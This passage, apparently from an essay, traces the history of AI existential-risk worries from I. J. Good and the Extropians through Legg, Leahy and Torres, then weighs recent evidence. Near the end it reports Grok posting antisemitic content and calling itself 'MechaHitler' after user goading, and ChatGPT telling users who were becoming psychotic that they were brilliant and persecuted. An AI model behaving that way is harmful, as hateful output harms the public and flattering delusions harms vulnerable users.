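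I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He thought the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The AI Doomers* plays a talk in which Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea.

Good's essay opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Like Yudkowsky, he went from hope to doom, but his change of mind is hard to attribute to the culture of a mailing list, because it came earlier, for a different reason, and he had not been a Singularitarian.

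Others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to the worry late, from machine learning. The two shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Fortune (2025) reported that both had warned about the risks of more powerful AI, and that a new political fund, Leading the Future, would help counter their case for regulation. They are not fully independent witnesses, because Bostrom and others had been publicising the arguments for years before they spoke out. But they knew how the systems worked and had professional reasons to find the arguments silly, so Metzger would at least need a separate explanation for why they were worried.

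### What the list did influence

Metzger's claims about how much the list mattered are better supported. *The AI Doomers* places Shane Legg, Bostrom, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange and Marvin Minsky in the Extropian circle. Minsky, who attended the 1956 summer programme that gave AI its name, had been working on AI for decades by the time of the list, so the circle must have taken in ideas as well as spread them.

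Legg's career is a better example of influence. Around 2000 he worked at Webmind with Goertzel, and he later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. He wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, became one of the most important AI laboratories in the world.

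None of this proves that Legg got his ambitions from the list. Still, a small group that discussed superintelligence when hardly anyone else took it seriously helped start both a leading laboratory and the movement that wants such laboratories to stop. Legg belongs partly to both, since he said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

Metzger's own side also has ties to the Extropians. He founded the Extropians' mailing list, and Verdon, his fellow board member at the Alliance, runs a company called Extropic. If descent from the Extropians were enough to discredit a view about AI, it would discredit the Alliance's views as much as the doomers'.

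### Two other tellers of the story

Connor Leahy gives nearly the same history as Metzger but wants the opposite policy. In *The AI Doomers* he says that today's talk of AI and its risks all descends from the Extropians, whom he calls a "weird" offshoot of 1980s futurism. He changed his own mind after reading a blog post in which Yudkowsky argued that something very smart would probably be hard to control. This is the kind of inheritance Metzger has in mind. But Leahy still thought general AI was decades away, and he dropped everything else only after seeing an early GPT language model, which convinced him that it was coming much sooner.

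Leahy now wants governments to make it illegal even to try to build superintelligence, much as they forbid people to make explosives in the backyard. He thinks the American companies would obey. He admits that an agreement with China would be very hard, and compares it to nuclear disarmament. The episode also includes a proposal for an international treaty that would not restrict self-driving cars or today's ChatGPT. The Alliance's comparison with licensing statistics does not really apply to such a narrow ban.

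Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, uses the history against both optimists and doomers. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius, 2023) discusses the acronym TESCREAL, which came up in Metzger's interview with Jaffee. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (Metzger's old movement), Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres treats them as one bundle.

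Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that this bundle produced the field of AI safety. The bundle's followers wanted a posthuman future among the stars and needed powerful technologies to get there, then realised that the same technologies could kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research. Torres says Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this, because it would also mean giving up the posthuman future, so they set out to make superintelligence safe instead. Torres counts Hassabis, who builds AI, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it, as believers in the same utopia. Torres also calls the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist", since posthumans would replace human beings.

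Torres is right that many of the founders hoped for such a future, and Yudkowsky has never hidden it. But Torres's claim that an "aligned" AI simply means one that brings about this utopia is weak. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers plain extinction as well as the destruction of humanity's potential, and a person can want to avoid being killed by a machine without wanting to become a machine. Metzger objects to the doomers because they lost faith in the transhuman future, while Torres objects because they still believe in it. Deciding between Metzger, Torres and Leahy requires evidence about what AI systems do, which the history doesn't provide.

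### Evidence that does not depend on the history

The campaigners in *The AI Doomers* offer some evidence of this kind. Elon Musk's company xAI thought its chatbot Grok's answers were too "woke" and tried to change them. Shortly afterwards, with a little goading from users, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic comments, which the company then took down. Nobody at xAI had intended this. The campaigners argue that developers can retrain a model or change its standing instructions, but don't understand the results well enough to adjust one trait without affecting others.

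They also describe long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged people who were becoming psychotic by telling them that they were brilliant and that a conspiracy was suppressing them. When someone asks ChatGPT directly how to treat such a person, it sensibly answers to tell them to get some sleep, so a model can evidently give the right answer about what to do without acting on it.

Readers can judge these cases without an opinion about the Extropians. The Alliance's proposal to punish the person who misuses the technology also fits the second case poorly, because the people harmed were the users themselves. A court could still hold the developer responsible.

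Both cases fall far short of extinction. Some of the people who became psychotic may have been vulnerable already, and neither case shows a chatbot carrying out a plan of its own. xAI could simply delete the posts. The campaigners themselves call today's systems toys compared with the ones they fear, and argue that developers who can't control today's systems are unlikely to control those. That is a reason to worry, but it isn't conclusive, because methods of control may also improve. Still, the cases make it harder to argue that the fear of uncontrolled AI has no basis more recent than the 1990s.
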